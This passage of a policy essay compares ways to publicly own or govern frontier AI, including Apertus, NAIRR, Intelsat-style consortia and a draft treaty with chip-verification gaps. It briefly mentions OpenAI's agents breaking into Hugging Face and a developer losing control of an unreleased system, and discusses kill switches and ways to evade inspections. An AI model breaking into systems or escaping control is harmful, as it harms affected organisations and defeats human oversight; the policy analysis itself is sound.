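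Apertus had the best score of the models tested on one multilingual test of commonsense reasoning. But on the Apertus team's own quiz about Switzerland, the 70-billion-parameter version scored 60.2% before chat training, while Alibaba's model scored 72.7%.

The stricter rules on data may explain part of the gap with Llama. The team had also not yet used the later stage in which a model is trained on problems with checkable answers, which had made many rival models better at mathematics and programming. A shortage of computing power doesn't explain the gap, since Meta trained a model of the same size on about as much text.

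The Swiss team released Apertus 1.5 in July 2026. According to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, the smaller model was trained on another 4 trillion tokens and the larger one on another 2 trillion. Liip, a Swiss digital agency, then compared Apertus 1.5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in practical use. On Liip's measure of answer quality, Apertus scored 59% and Luna scored 87%. Their previous versions had scored 40% and 70% respectively, so Apertus gained 19 points but the gap narrowed only from 30 points to 28.

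*One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that Apertus has more than four million downloads and some real uses, but also weaknesses on important tasks. Downloads are a poor measure of use because one automated system can download the same file many times.

Apertus gives small organisations more independence than a stronger open model does. At one byte per weight, the larger version of Apertus fits on a single 80-gigabyte accelerator, while Kimi K3 needs dozens. A Swiss hospital could run Apertus in its own building, but couldn't use it to find the flaws that a model like Heron would.

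Many people may be unable to run even a small model. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University report, points out that an open licence is little use to people without the data, computers and expertise to run a system. The international alliance that certifies software as a "digital public good" had not yet certified any AI systems.

### Public computing in the United States

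The United States has paid for access to computers instead of building a national model. In January 2023 a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which would give academics computing power, data and software. The National Science Foundation started a much smaller pilot a year later with ten other federal agencies and 25 companies and non-profits. In 2025 the foundation began looking for an organisation to run a permanent version.

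Researchers apply for time on NAIRR's machines and keep control of what they build. NAIRR helps people who want to study or adapt models, but it owns no frontier weights, so it can't open any. The pilot also depended on gifts from the industry it might counterbalance, including about $30 million in computing and software from Nvidia and $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft. A university that relies on such gifts is more independent than one that pays full price, but the donors can stop giving.

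### Private developers as utilities

Governments often let a private company own an electricity grid or a water network but control its prices and require it to serve everyone on fair terms. The regulator usually lets the company charge enough to cover its running costs and the wear on its equipment, plus a reasonable return on the money invested.

Rate-of-return regulation is hard to apply to a model because nobody knows how long the model will stay useful. Suppose a model called Heron cost $600 million to develop and costs $100 million a year to run, and the regulator allows a 10% return. If the regulator expects Heron to last two years, the company may earn $460 million in the first year, made up of $300 million of the development cost, $100 million in running costs and a $60 million return. If the regulator expects it to last four years, the permitted income is $310 million. A water pipe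 lasts for decades, so a two-year error in its expected life would barely change the bill.

The access rules are more promising than the price rules. A utility normally can't refuse a customer without a reason the regulator accepts, and a rejected customer can appeal. Companies that could not get Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 in June 2026 had neither protection. But a duty to serve everyone equally conflicts with giving defenders a period of early access, so the law would have to let the regulator approve early access for water utilities and explain how it chose them.

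Utility regulation leaves the weights with the company and does not by itself open them. It could even delay opening, since a regulator that has promised investors a return may not want free copies to eliminate it.

### Public stakes in AI companies

In June 2026 politicians from opposite ends of American politics proposed that the public own part of the largest AI companies. President Trump said such a stake "almost becomes a partnership with the American public", according to The Sun Daily's *Will AI become a public utility?* (2026), a column by a Reuters writer. Officials had held early talks with companies about voluntarily giving up shares. Fortune (2026) reports that the White House had not disclosed how large a stake it wanted or how it would use the stake.

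Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would impose a one-time tax, payable in shares, equal to half the equity of companies with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue, according to Aruba Today's *Bernie Sanders pushes 50-percent public stake in AI giants*. Companies that also have other large businesses would have to separate those businesses from their AI work. The shares would go into a public fund worth an estimated $7 trillion, and a seven-member commission would vote them. The president would nominate the commission's members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would have to approve them.

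The commission could block decisions it thought harmful. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, presents this as a way for the public to slow AI down. Half the votes are enough to stop a resolution that needs a majority, but not to pass one. Shareholders also rarely vote on individual products, so the commission would need allies on the board to affect the release of a particular model.

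The fund would pay out 5% of its value a year, or about $350 billion, just over $1,000 for each American. Fast-growing companies often pay no dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares to raise the money. If it sold 5% of its holding each year, its stake would drop from 50% to 47.5% after one year and to about 30% after ten, and the public would lose its power to block decisions.

Sanders's office compares the plan with funds in Norway and Alaska. These are reasonable precedents for sharing money but poor ones for controlling companies. Norway's main fund invests only abroad and normally holds no more than 10% of any company's shares, partly to avoid running businesses. The American government's 10% stake in the chip maker Intel is a closer precedent. The government paid about $10 billion for the stake in August 2025, and it was worth $50 billion by June 2026. This gain doesn't show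 how the government would vote if safety and profit conflicted.

Sanders had no official cosponsors when he introduced the bill, and a smaller stake than it proposes seems more likely. Quartz (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI has called for a public fund to share AI's gains, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested taxes on AI companies could pay for a basic income. Taxes would share the money without giving the state any votes in the companies. That would suit people who mainly worry about inequality, but those who now decide what to build would continue to do so.

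### Open Global Investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) would rather spread shares in AI companies around the world than give half of them to one government. One or more companies would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly all kinds of work. Individuals, pension funds and governments anywhere, including governments that compete with the host country, could buy shares. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them, impose punitive taxes or force foreign shareholders to sell.

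Bostrom's example has three classes of share, which give equal claims on profits but carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share respectively. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares. The other two classes might be limited to citizens of countries that accept common safety rules, with some of the 1,000-vote shares reserved for founders and other important parties.

Share classes with different voting rights can largely separate control of a company from its profit. For example, suppose 90% of the shares carry one vote each, 9% carry ten and 1% carry a thousand. The holders of the last class would receive 1% of the profit but have about 85% of the votes. A Brazilian pension fund holding one-vote shares could profit from such a company while having little say in whether it published a model.

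Existing law protects shareholders, and Bostrom thinks this law would be more reliable than an institution invented in a hurry. Rich and influential people in many countries would also lose money if a government seized or sabotaged the company. The company could make seizure even harder by putting data centres in several countries. Each state in a group could hold a cryptographic key, and the data centres would stop unless enough of those states kept sending approval.

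Bostrom also argues that this would be fairer than an American government project. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything. If all Americans owned equal shares of the project and nobody else owned any, the coefficient would be about 0.96. For share ownership worldwide, it is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92.

This comparison shows that broad investment would include more countries, but it is weak evidence about how power would be distributed. Most of the world's people own no shares, so they would have no direct stake under either arrangement. The American project would give a cleaner in Ohio the same stake as a billionaire. Bostrom's special voting shares would also distribute control much less equally than ownership. He replies that governments and charities could buy shares for people who can't afford them, and that taxes on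 the profits would benefit many more people.

A more serious problem is that protecting investors can conflict with stopping a dangerous project. Bostrom would let the host government halt development until the company met safety standards. A two-year halt could wipe out most of the shares' value, and investors would probably say the government had in effect seized their property. The more people owned shares, the more pressure the government would face to let development continue.

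In a preamble to a later version, Bostrom says he isn't highly confident in the model and calls it "basically the status quo." Its similarity to current arrangements makes it the easiest of these proposals to adopt. It would widen ownership and give investors firmer promises, but most of the public control would have to come from regulation that governments have yet to write.

### How Comsat and Intelsat worked

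Governments have jointly owned a profitable new technology before. In the early 1960s, the United States led in communications satellites but was losing the space race to the Soviet Union. The telephone company AT&T planned its own satellite system, mainly to connect rich countries, because most international calls were between the United States and Europe. American officials wanted a system that also reached poorer countries, where the United States was competing with the Soviet Union for influence.

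In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat. Telephone and telegraph companies bought half its shares and the general public bought the rest. Each group chose six of the fifteen directors, and the US president appointed the other three. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) reports that Comsat raised $200 million in its first share sale, about $2 billion in today's money.

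Comsat then became the American member and manager of Intelsat, an organisation that the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia formed in August 1964. Members paid for the satellites in proportion to their expected use and received a return on their investment. They could use each other's inventions and technical data free of charge, and they owned the ground stations in their own countries. Comsat hired other companies to build the satellites, and a country's investment entitled it to a share of these contracts only if its companies could match their rivals on price and quality.

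Votes also depended on expected use, which officials estimated from telephone traffic. They counted American calls to distant places such as Hawaii and Guam as well as calls abroad, which raised the US share to 60.1%. Under the rules, that share could never fall below 50.5%, so nothing could pass without American support.

The United States couldn't decide everything alone, though. Fourteen kinds of important decision required another 12.5% of the votes beyond its own, so it needed at least some European support. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if members still disagreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5%, so the United States could then overcome European opposition with their votes. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

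Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and covered every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Many developing countries joined. The satellites stayed above the same point on Earth, so these countries could use simpler and cheaper ground stations than AT&T's plan would have required. Intelsat also had to charge rich and poor countries the same prices, so when competition later forced prices down on busy routes, poor countries paid less too.

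American dominance of Intelsat was meant to be temporary. The United States had promised to renegotiate the 1964 agreement in order to reach it quickly. The new terms, which took effect in 1973, limited the American vote to 40%, moved management from Comsat to Intelsat itself by 1979, and allowed members to set up separate regional systems.

Intelsat had almost no competition in international satellite communications for over a decade. The Soviet rival, Intersputnik, began only in 1971 and stayed small. Intelsat then lost customers to domestic satellites, regional satellites and finally fibre-optic cables. After the Cold War the United States no longer needed satellites to win support abroad, and the members privatised Intelsat in 2001.

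### An Intelsat for AI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a detailed but tentative plan based on this history. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Most already share intelligence or provide essential parts of the chip supply chain. They would hire one or more existing AI companies to build AGI and ban frontier training for AI research anywhere else in their territory.

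The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other founders would share 15%. Countries that stopped training frontier models would share 10% for free, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Releasing weights, deploying a model or changing its basic values would require two thirds of the votes and the consent of at least six founders.

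Because only countries could vote, the United States might be able to reach a two-thirds majority by itself. If companies bought the whole 23% and the project counted votes only among countries, the United States would have 52 of the 77 voting points, or 67.5%. The only remaining check would then be the requirement that six founders consent.

The plan also tries to stop the United States from taking the finished system. Half the data centres would be abroad, every founder would have access to switches that could shut them all down, and six founders would have to cooperate to decrypt the weights. These measures protect a stored copy better than a working one, because the chips that run a model need decrypted weights. If any founder could trigger the switches, one hostile or frightened government could stop the whole project.

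Intelsat's history supports part of this plan. It shows that the United States may accept limits on its own power if it gets most of what it wants quickly, and that allies may accept an unequal arrangement if the alternative is exclusion. The first agreement also came quickly, only two years after the law that created Comsat.

But those negotiations were quick because the Europeans had a weak position. They considered building a rival system but realised that they lacked the technology, and the United States controlled the rockets. AI has several strong developers, so a consortium that took two years to set up would have many competitors before it trained anything. The ban on outside training therefore matters more than the voting shares, and it depends on a treaty that other powers, including China, would have to accept and let others check their compliance with.

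Satellites were also hard to copy. Intelsat could share technical data with its members because each still needed a rocket and millions of dollars to use the data, whereas a member that obtained a model's weights could run them immediately. American export rules already made it difficult for Intelsat to get information from military satellite programmes, and Forethought expects AGI to have greater military importance. Forethought suggests giving the full technology to only a few close allies. Most countries would then use the models through hosted access, much as they now use American commercial models, but would also receive a small share of the income.

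The renegotiation in 1973 may be the hardest part to repeat. The United States expected its lead in satellites to shrink, so it gave up influence it was likely to lose anyway. A country that controls AGI may expect its lead to grow, and by the renegotiation date it might be too strong for anyone to hold it to its promise.

### What CERN shows

CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, is the other common model. Twelve countries founded it in 1954, and it now has 25 members. They contribute according to national income, but each has one vote in the governing council. CERN owns its accelerators, including the Large Hadron Collider, and scientists from around the world use them.

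CERN is good evidence that states can fund expensive research together for decades and let scientists choose the experiments on merit. It is much weaker evidence that states could run an AI company, because CERN didn't have to beat a competitor to market. Its council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and the collider first ran in 2008. An AI project that took fourteen years would be useless to its members, and even a one-year delay could leave it behind models that anyone can download.

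CERN's founding convention bars it from military work and requires it to make its results generally available. Its members could agree to this because particle measurements don't give anyone a weapon, and no member loses customers when they are published. At an AI laboratory, publishing results and employing staff from dozens of countries would both be security risks. Bostrom also notes that a joint laboratory wouldn't stop countries and companies from running their own projects, so it could become one more competitor in the race.

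The term "CERN for AI" is now used loosely. In February 2025 the European Commission used the comparison for a plan to put €20 billion into large AI data centres through public-private partnerships. The sum is over ten times CERN's annual budget, but most of it would buy computers for others to use, so the plan resembles NAIRR more than a single laboratory with its own model.

A laboratory that worked only on safety methods or scientific models would resemble CERN more closely. It could publish its results without giving anyone dangerous capabilities, and it would not have to get them before its competitors. But it would give its members little control over the companies at the frontier.

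### Cost, procurement and politics

*The government has no business in AI* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article by the economist Jeremy Nighohossian, argues that a government model would be expensive and "obsolete before it was finished". Governments would have to buy scarce chips and compete for engineers with the richest companies in history. Politicians would fight over where to put data centres and attach conditions about unions or domestic equipment. Nighohossian's examples of slow public technology include the failed launch of Healthcare.gov, the American health-insurance website.

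Cost is a weaker objection than it was. By the usual estimate, the first release of the larger Apertus model took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, while most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶. A public laboratory could reach 10²⁶ with sixteen times the computing power used for Apertus, which would cost roughly $290 million at the same prices. Experiments and failed attempts would add a lot, but a large country could still afford it. Finding people who know how to turn that computing power into a frontier model would be harder, as would paying for a new model every few months.

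Comsat avoided some procurement problems by hiring private companies to build satellites, and Forethought's consortium would likewise hire private companies to build AI. This is faster than creating a new laboratory, but it leaves the public owner dependent on its contractor. Only people who could have built the system can easily tell whether a contractor has hidden a weakness or delivered its second-best model. Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir want governments to hire such people permanently. These recruits would have to accept lower pay than a private laboratory offers, as the Swiss academics presumably did.

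A public option doesn't always have to be at the frontier. A public model that is a year behind can still summarise medical records or translate official letters, which limits what companies can charge for the same work. But it can't protect a country that loses access to the newest hacking model in the middle of an attack.

Political control is a more serious objection. Whoever runs a public model decides which sources it relies on and how it answers disputed questions, and Nighohossian expects those choices to change with the party in power. Private owners make the same choices, but customers can switch companies more easily than citizens can avoid a model their government uses everywhere.

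Apertus partly answers this concern, because its makers published the principles they trained it to follow. In a survey, each of the eleven principles had the approval of more than 92% of the people who took a side on it. Anyone can also inspect the training data, and can run an old version if a later one becomes a mouthpiece. But agreement on broad principles such as preventing harm doesn't settle how a model should answer a question about immigration. The team also used an Alibaba model to judge which of Apertus's answers on controversial subjects best followed the Swiss principles, so a foreign company's judgement had some influence even on this public model.

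The state would also have a conflict of interest if it both owned and regulated a developer. If it owned half of Heron's developer, the public would bear $10 million of the $20 million the company would lose each month by publishing the weights. A commission that pays every household a dividend would find it hard to approve a long pause in development, however dangerous the next model looked. It would also have a reason to be stricter with competitors the state didn't own.

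Norway deals with a similar conflict in the oil industry by having separate bodies own shares, manage the resource and enforce safety rules. That could work for AI if the safety regulator had its own budget and a head whom the owner couldn't fire at will. It would work less well in the United States if the president chose both the commissioners who vote the shares and the official who decides whether a model is safe. A small non-voting stake would reduce the conflict, but it wouldn't provide the control that Sanders wants.

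### Whether public owners publish more

The best evidence that public ownership leads to openness comes from institutions that didn't need the income. Apertus's makers published everything on the first day. CERN put its World Wide Web software into the public domain in 1993, and the public genome project also gave away its data. In each case, taxpayers had already covered the cost, and the people doing the work gained more from wide use than from secrecy.

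But none of these institutions had to publish a frontier hacking model. Apertus was easy to open because it added little danger beyond that of models people could already download. Governments are often more secretive than companies about technology with military value, and a spy agency that owned Heron might keep it closed for as long as the security flaws Heron found stayed useful. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* notes that the first project to build AGI could return power to others by publishing its models, but that the project itself would decide whether to do so.

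The source of funding probably affects whether weights are published more than who owns the shares. A university laboratory with a fixed grant loses no income when it publishes, but a sovereign wealth fund does, as does a utility or a consortium that has promised its members a return. Sanders's announcement doesn't commit the companies to publishing any weights, and a public that relied on its dividend might vote against publication.

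Forethought's consortium would make it especially hard to release model weights. A release would need two thirds of the votes, and the other members would have at most 48%, so the United States could keep every model closed indefinitely by not voting for release. The founders could make release the default before there was any income to protect. Each model's weights would then be released on a set date unless two thirds of the votes and six founders agreed to a delay and named the danger that justified it.

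## Treaties that limit or share powerful AI

The nine founding states in Forethought's plan could ban rival training at home, but not in China. A treaty that included China could ban it there too, because each member would impose the same limits on its own developers. Negotiators would have to settle what the treaty limits, which states must join before it takes effect, what members gain, how they check on each other, and what happens to a state that cheats.

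A treaty can limit chips, research, training or release. Limits on the first three stop developers from building a dangerous model. A limit on release leaves them free to build one, but it lets people keep using AI and requires far fewer inspections.

### A draft treaty against superintelligence

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The book argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The draft treaty would forbid states from building such a system or letting anyone else build one. In the preface, the drafters say they aren't experts in international law and that their numbers are guesses.

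Article IV limits training by the number of calculations.

| Calculations | New model | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10²² | Allowed without a report | Allowed without a report |
| 10²² to 10²³ | Allowed after a report and review | Allowed after a report and review |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | Allowed after a report and review | Banned |
| Over 10²⁴ | Banned | Banned |

These limits are very low. The larger Apertus model took about six times the maximum, so the treaty would bar the Swiss universities from building it again. It would end most work on new large language models, including models far behind the frontier. A new International Superintelligence Agency would review the reported runs and could pause any it found concerning. Two thirds of its executive council could approve exceptions, such as for medicine or self-driving cars.

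The council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. No member would have a veto, so eight members could order an inspection of an American or Chinese data centre. This would be a large concession for the United States and China, which both have vetoes on the Security Council.

Articles V and VI deal with chips. Within 120 days, states would have to move every large set of AI chips to a site they had declared to the agency. A set counts as large if it has more total computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. States would update their lists of these chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. The agency would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and a factory it couldn't monitor would have to stop making them.

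The agency would normally refuse sales of AI chips to countries outside the treaty. Apart from safety, the main benefit of joining would be a supply of chips, since members would get no right to use one another's models.

The treaty's articles don't specify how many states must ratify it before it takes effect, but its chip rules can't work without the countries that make the chips. Taiwan makes most advanced chips but isn't a UN member, and China claims the island as Chinese territory. The United States and China would therefore have to agree on who could sign the treaty on Taiwan's behalf before inspectors could enter its chip factories.

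### Limits on research

*Article VIII* restricts five kinds of research: better methods for building frontier models, training spread across many sites or ordinary computers, approaches to AI other than machine learning, better ways to manufacture AI chips, and better chip designs. The agency would classify each project as either banned or controlled, which means the state monitors it. Nobody could fund, teach, publish or host banned research.

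The training cap depends on these restrictions. If methods improved threefold a year, models that take 10²⁶ calculations to train today could be trained under the cap in a little over four years. Research on spreading training across separate sets of chips is a more immediate threat. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ calculations. Twenty such sets, joined over the internet, could do it in three months, using about $10 million worth of chips. Joining them would break the treaty, but each set would look legal to anyone who found it.

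Research is also the hardest thing to police. The agency would interview AI researchers, track where former ones live and work, and place auditors in risky organisations. A note to the draft cites David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who estimated that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge amount of computing power to build a frontier model. A group that small would be easy to watch, but a secret project could use people outside it, who could start from the methods in thousands of published papers.

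The nearest precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thought of it. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after similar information came out elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates free speech. Few people outside government worked on bomb design, whereas students all over the world learn how to train AI models. Banning further teaching would therefore restrict ordinary life much more than the nuclear rule did.

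### What inspectors would catch and miss

The draft combines several methods because each has large gaps.

| Method | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Declared data centres | Forbidden training at known sites | Hidden sites and small sets of chips |
| Chip tracking | New chips that disappear on the way to a customer | Chips sold before the treaty without good records |
| Checks on how chips are used | Training disguised as ordinary use | Small runs, and tricks the checkers don't know about |
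| Satellites and other intelligence | Large buildings, power lines and cooling equipment | A few hundred chips inside a factory or office |
| Challenge inspections | Forbidden work at a suspected site | Sites nobody suspects |
| Whistleblowers | Secret plans, false records and hidden chips | Small, loyal teams and frightened employees |

At a declared site, inspectors could measure power use and network traffic or install cameras. They could also ask the operator for a list of the chips' work and rerun part of it at the agency's own facility. If the agency couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

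These methods work best against very large projects. A run of 10²⁶ calculations over three months would need about 32,000 H100s and 45 megawatts of power, if each chip ran at 40% of its top speed and used 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. A government would struggle to hide that. A run just over the draft's cap would need only about 325 chips and half a megawatt, which is as much power as many factories use, so the treaty would be much better at stopping another frontier model than at enforcing the cap.

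The chance of detection also depends on how long a secret project takes. If intelligence agencies and whistleblowers together had a 20% chance of exposing a project in any month, they would have a 49% chance of catching a three-month training run before it finished. If the state first needed 15 months to gather chips and build the site, that chance would rise to 98%. Chip tracking is valuable mainly because it makes a state that cheats take those extra months.

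Under the draft, a state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a challenge. It couldn't remove thousands of chips in that time, but it could easily copy a model to a portable drive and erase the original. Officials could, though, search people and vehicles leaving the site. The state must also approve the inspectors, which could cause delay. Agreeing on lists of inspectors in advance would shorten this, but a state that was cheating would have a strong reason to object to the names.

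Whistleblowers can reveal what cameras can't record, such as an order to falsify records. The draft would cancel confidentiality agreements that stop them from speaking and would require members to offer them and their families asylum. The asylum offer would help much less if a whistleblower's government has taken away her passport.

None of these methods can retrieve weights that are already public. The draft doesn't order anyone to delete existing models, and such an order could not be enforced for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has been on private disks since November. A user could also keep training an open model. The 10²² allowance would let them train Kimi K3, without reporting it, on about 600 million tokens, twice as many as *Deep Ignorance* used in its hostile fine-tuning.

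Even the chip limit would allow people to run such a model, because it restricts speed but not memory. Nvidia's H20 accelerator has 96 gigabytes of memory but only about 15% of an H100's speed. A hundred H20s would stay under the limit and could hold three copies of K3's weights. Negotiators could fix this by adding a memory limit, but a treaty signed today would still protect people only from models that come after K3.1 Pro.

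### What follows a breach

A state that suspected another of cheating would complain to that state and to the agency. The accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, order the state to give up chips, or call for sanctions.

As a last resort, Article XII would let members sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment, including in countries that never joined. The draft justifies this as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to self-defence after an armed attack, and lawyers disagree about how early a state may act. Members would also promise not to treat an attack under Article XII as a provocation, but this promise would not bind a country outside the treaty, which might have nuclear weapons.

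The threat is credible against a small country with one secret data centre but barely credible against the United States or China, so a treaty between those two would last only while both preferred mutual restraint to a race. A state could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large sets of chips first, and other members could still attack it later. Those terms make leaving unattractive, but they also give states a good reason not to sign.

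### Limits in return for access

A milder treaty could let states keep building models but regulate when they release them. Members would accept the same release schedule in exchange for access to each other's models. Heron's schedule might work this way.

1. In month 0, testers from several member states try to misuse an altered copy of Heron on the developer's own servers. Water utilities in every member state get hosted access.
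2. In month 3, the public in every member state gets hosted access on the same terms.
3. In month 12, a joint panel either approves the release of the weights or names the attack that still has no adequate defence. Until then, no member lets its developers publish a comparable model.

This treaty would remove the biggest weakness of a national schedule: a foreign developer can publish a similar model after five months. In Commey's formula, a 12-month window gives defenders a 51% chance of finishing first if adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 2.4 a year. If the treaty halved that rate by delaying rival releases, the chance would rise to 66%. The remaining substitutes would come from theft, leaks and distillation.

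Members could also easily check each other's compliance. Anyone can see whether Moonshot or Meta has put weights online, so nobody would need to track chips or monitor scientists. But a member that published too early would do irreversible harm, so the penalty would have to deter it beforehand, perhaps through the automatic loss of access to the other members' models. Governments could also secretly use a model to attack each other during the delay, and this treaty wouldn't stop a company from losing control of a system it hadn't released.

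Hedlin argues that the United States could reach such a deal more easily if it published its own frontier models. Both governments would then be giving up something similar, and China would have less reason to see an American proposal as a trick to cripple its industry. The point about bargaining is right, but it would be strange to start by publishing dangerous weights to gain a stronger position. The United States could instead offer access to its closed models, which would benefit China's developers and hospitals more than another open model would.

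### What the nuclear bargain achieved

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is the best-known treaty that gives countries access to a technology in return for limits on its use. Five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons kept them and promised to negotiate disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire any and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they got a right to peaceful nuclear technology, with help from countries that already had it.

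The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties. India, Israel and Pakistan built nuclear weapons without ever joining, and North Korea joined, withdrew and then tested one. This is a good record, since many officials in the early 1960s expected far more nuclear states by now, though alliances and the cost of a bomb also help explain it. An AI treaty with the same record would not be good enough for Yudkowsky and Soares, who believe that one superintelligence anywhere would kill everyone. A treaty that only delayed the release of hacking models could still work with four defectors, at least if they were months behind the frontier.

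India's 1974 nuclear test shows the danger of sharing technology that can also be used to make weapons. Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water to run it. India promised to use them peacefully but accepted no inspections. In 1974 it exploded a device containing plutonium from that reactor and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. India hadn't signed the NPT, so it didn't break that treaty. The supplier countries responded by agreeing on stricter export rules.

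A supplier that gives a state the weights of a powerful model can ask for a promise about their use but can't see what the state does with them. If the supplier hosts the model instead, it can notice misuse and cut off access. But it can also cut off access for political reasons, as happened to foreign users of Mythos 5 in June. A treaty should therefore forbid a supplier to withdraw access unless a joint body agrees that the member has broken the rules, but allow a short emergency suspension while that body decides.

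The IAEA's experience also shows the limits of inspecting only declared sites. Iraq was a member in good standing while it ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s, partly in buildings next to those the inspectors visited. Inspectors uncovered it only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The IAEA then drew up an additional agreement that gives it wider access, but states do not have to sign it.

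Nuclear inspectors can detect theft by counting material, and they treat eight kilograms of missing plutonium as enough for a bomb. Counting would not reveal the theft of an AI model, because a thief can copy it and leave the original in place. This is why nearly every plan for verifying an AI treaty relies on counting chips instead.

### Dates, a grace period and a fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is a closer precedent for a release schedule because it set dates. Rich countries first agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. As evidence of damage grew and replacement chemicals improved, they moved the deadlines earlier, and most had stopped producing CFCs by 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010, and from 1991 a fund paid their extra costs of switching.

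Members of the Montreal Protocol can speed up the timetable for chemicals already on the list by a two-thirds vote that includes most rich and most poor countries. The change binds all members without a new treaty. An AI agreement would need something similar, since a threshold that takes five years to renegotiate would be useless. Members also had to stop trading CFCs with countries outside the protocol, which gave those countries a reason to join. Every country eventually joined, and production of the listed chemicals has fallen by about 99%.

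The grace period would work badly for AI. CFC production grew in China and India while rich countries were closing their factories, which was tolerable because the damage depended on the world's total emissions over decades. If poorer countries could publish dangerous models for ten more years, developers would publish from there. A fund would work much better, since it could pay small utilities everywhere to install fixes and give poorer countries hosted access or computing power in place of the extra time.

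The protocol also worked because most companies could sell the replacements at a profit, and because scientists could detect violations by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after China closed illegal factories. Training a forbidden AI model leaves no such trace in the air, but published weights are as easy to detect as CFCs. This is another reason to expect a treaty on release to work better than one on research.

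### Where diplomacy stood at the end of 2026

A 2026 treaty created the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Its founders signed on 16 July and included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) also lists Brazil. China ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to the decision printed in 北京日报's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). By then the organisation had 38 founding members, and China was the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

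The organisation's stated aims are cooperation and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", and China wants it to help poorer countries build their own abilities. It could therefore be a useful place to share models. Its announced aims don't include limits on training or release, so members get access, as in the nuclear bargain, but don't have to accept restraint in return.

The United States and China have announced less formal arrangements. In May, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start the first AI talks under the Trump administration (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026)). After they met in Washington in September, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents in a fact sheet (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). Both governments confirmed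 the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

An incident channel between the US and China could prevent a disaster. If OpenAI's agents broke into a Chinese hospital the way they broke into Hugging Face, the US government could quickly tell the Chinese government that this wasn't an American attack. But it isn't clear which incidents the channel would cover or what each side would have to disclose (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

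*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. This is the most promising step toward a shared release schedule, because neither country would accept the other's test results without knowing how it tests. But Bessent stated only an expectation, and at the Shenzhen meeting nine days later Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

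Bessent then told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. Even a signed agreement would be hard to verify, since a human who approves every target a computer suggests would satisfy the wording.

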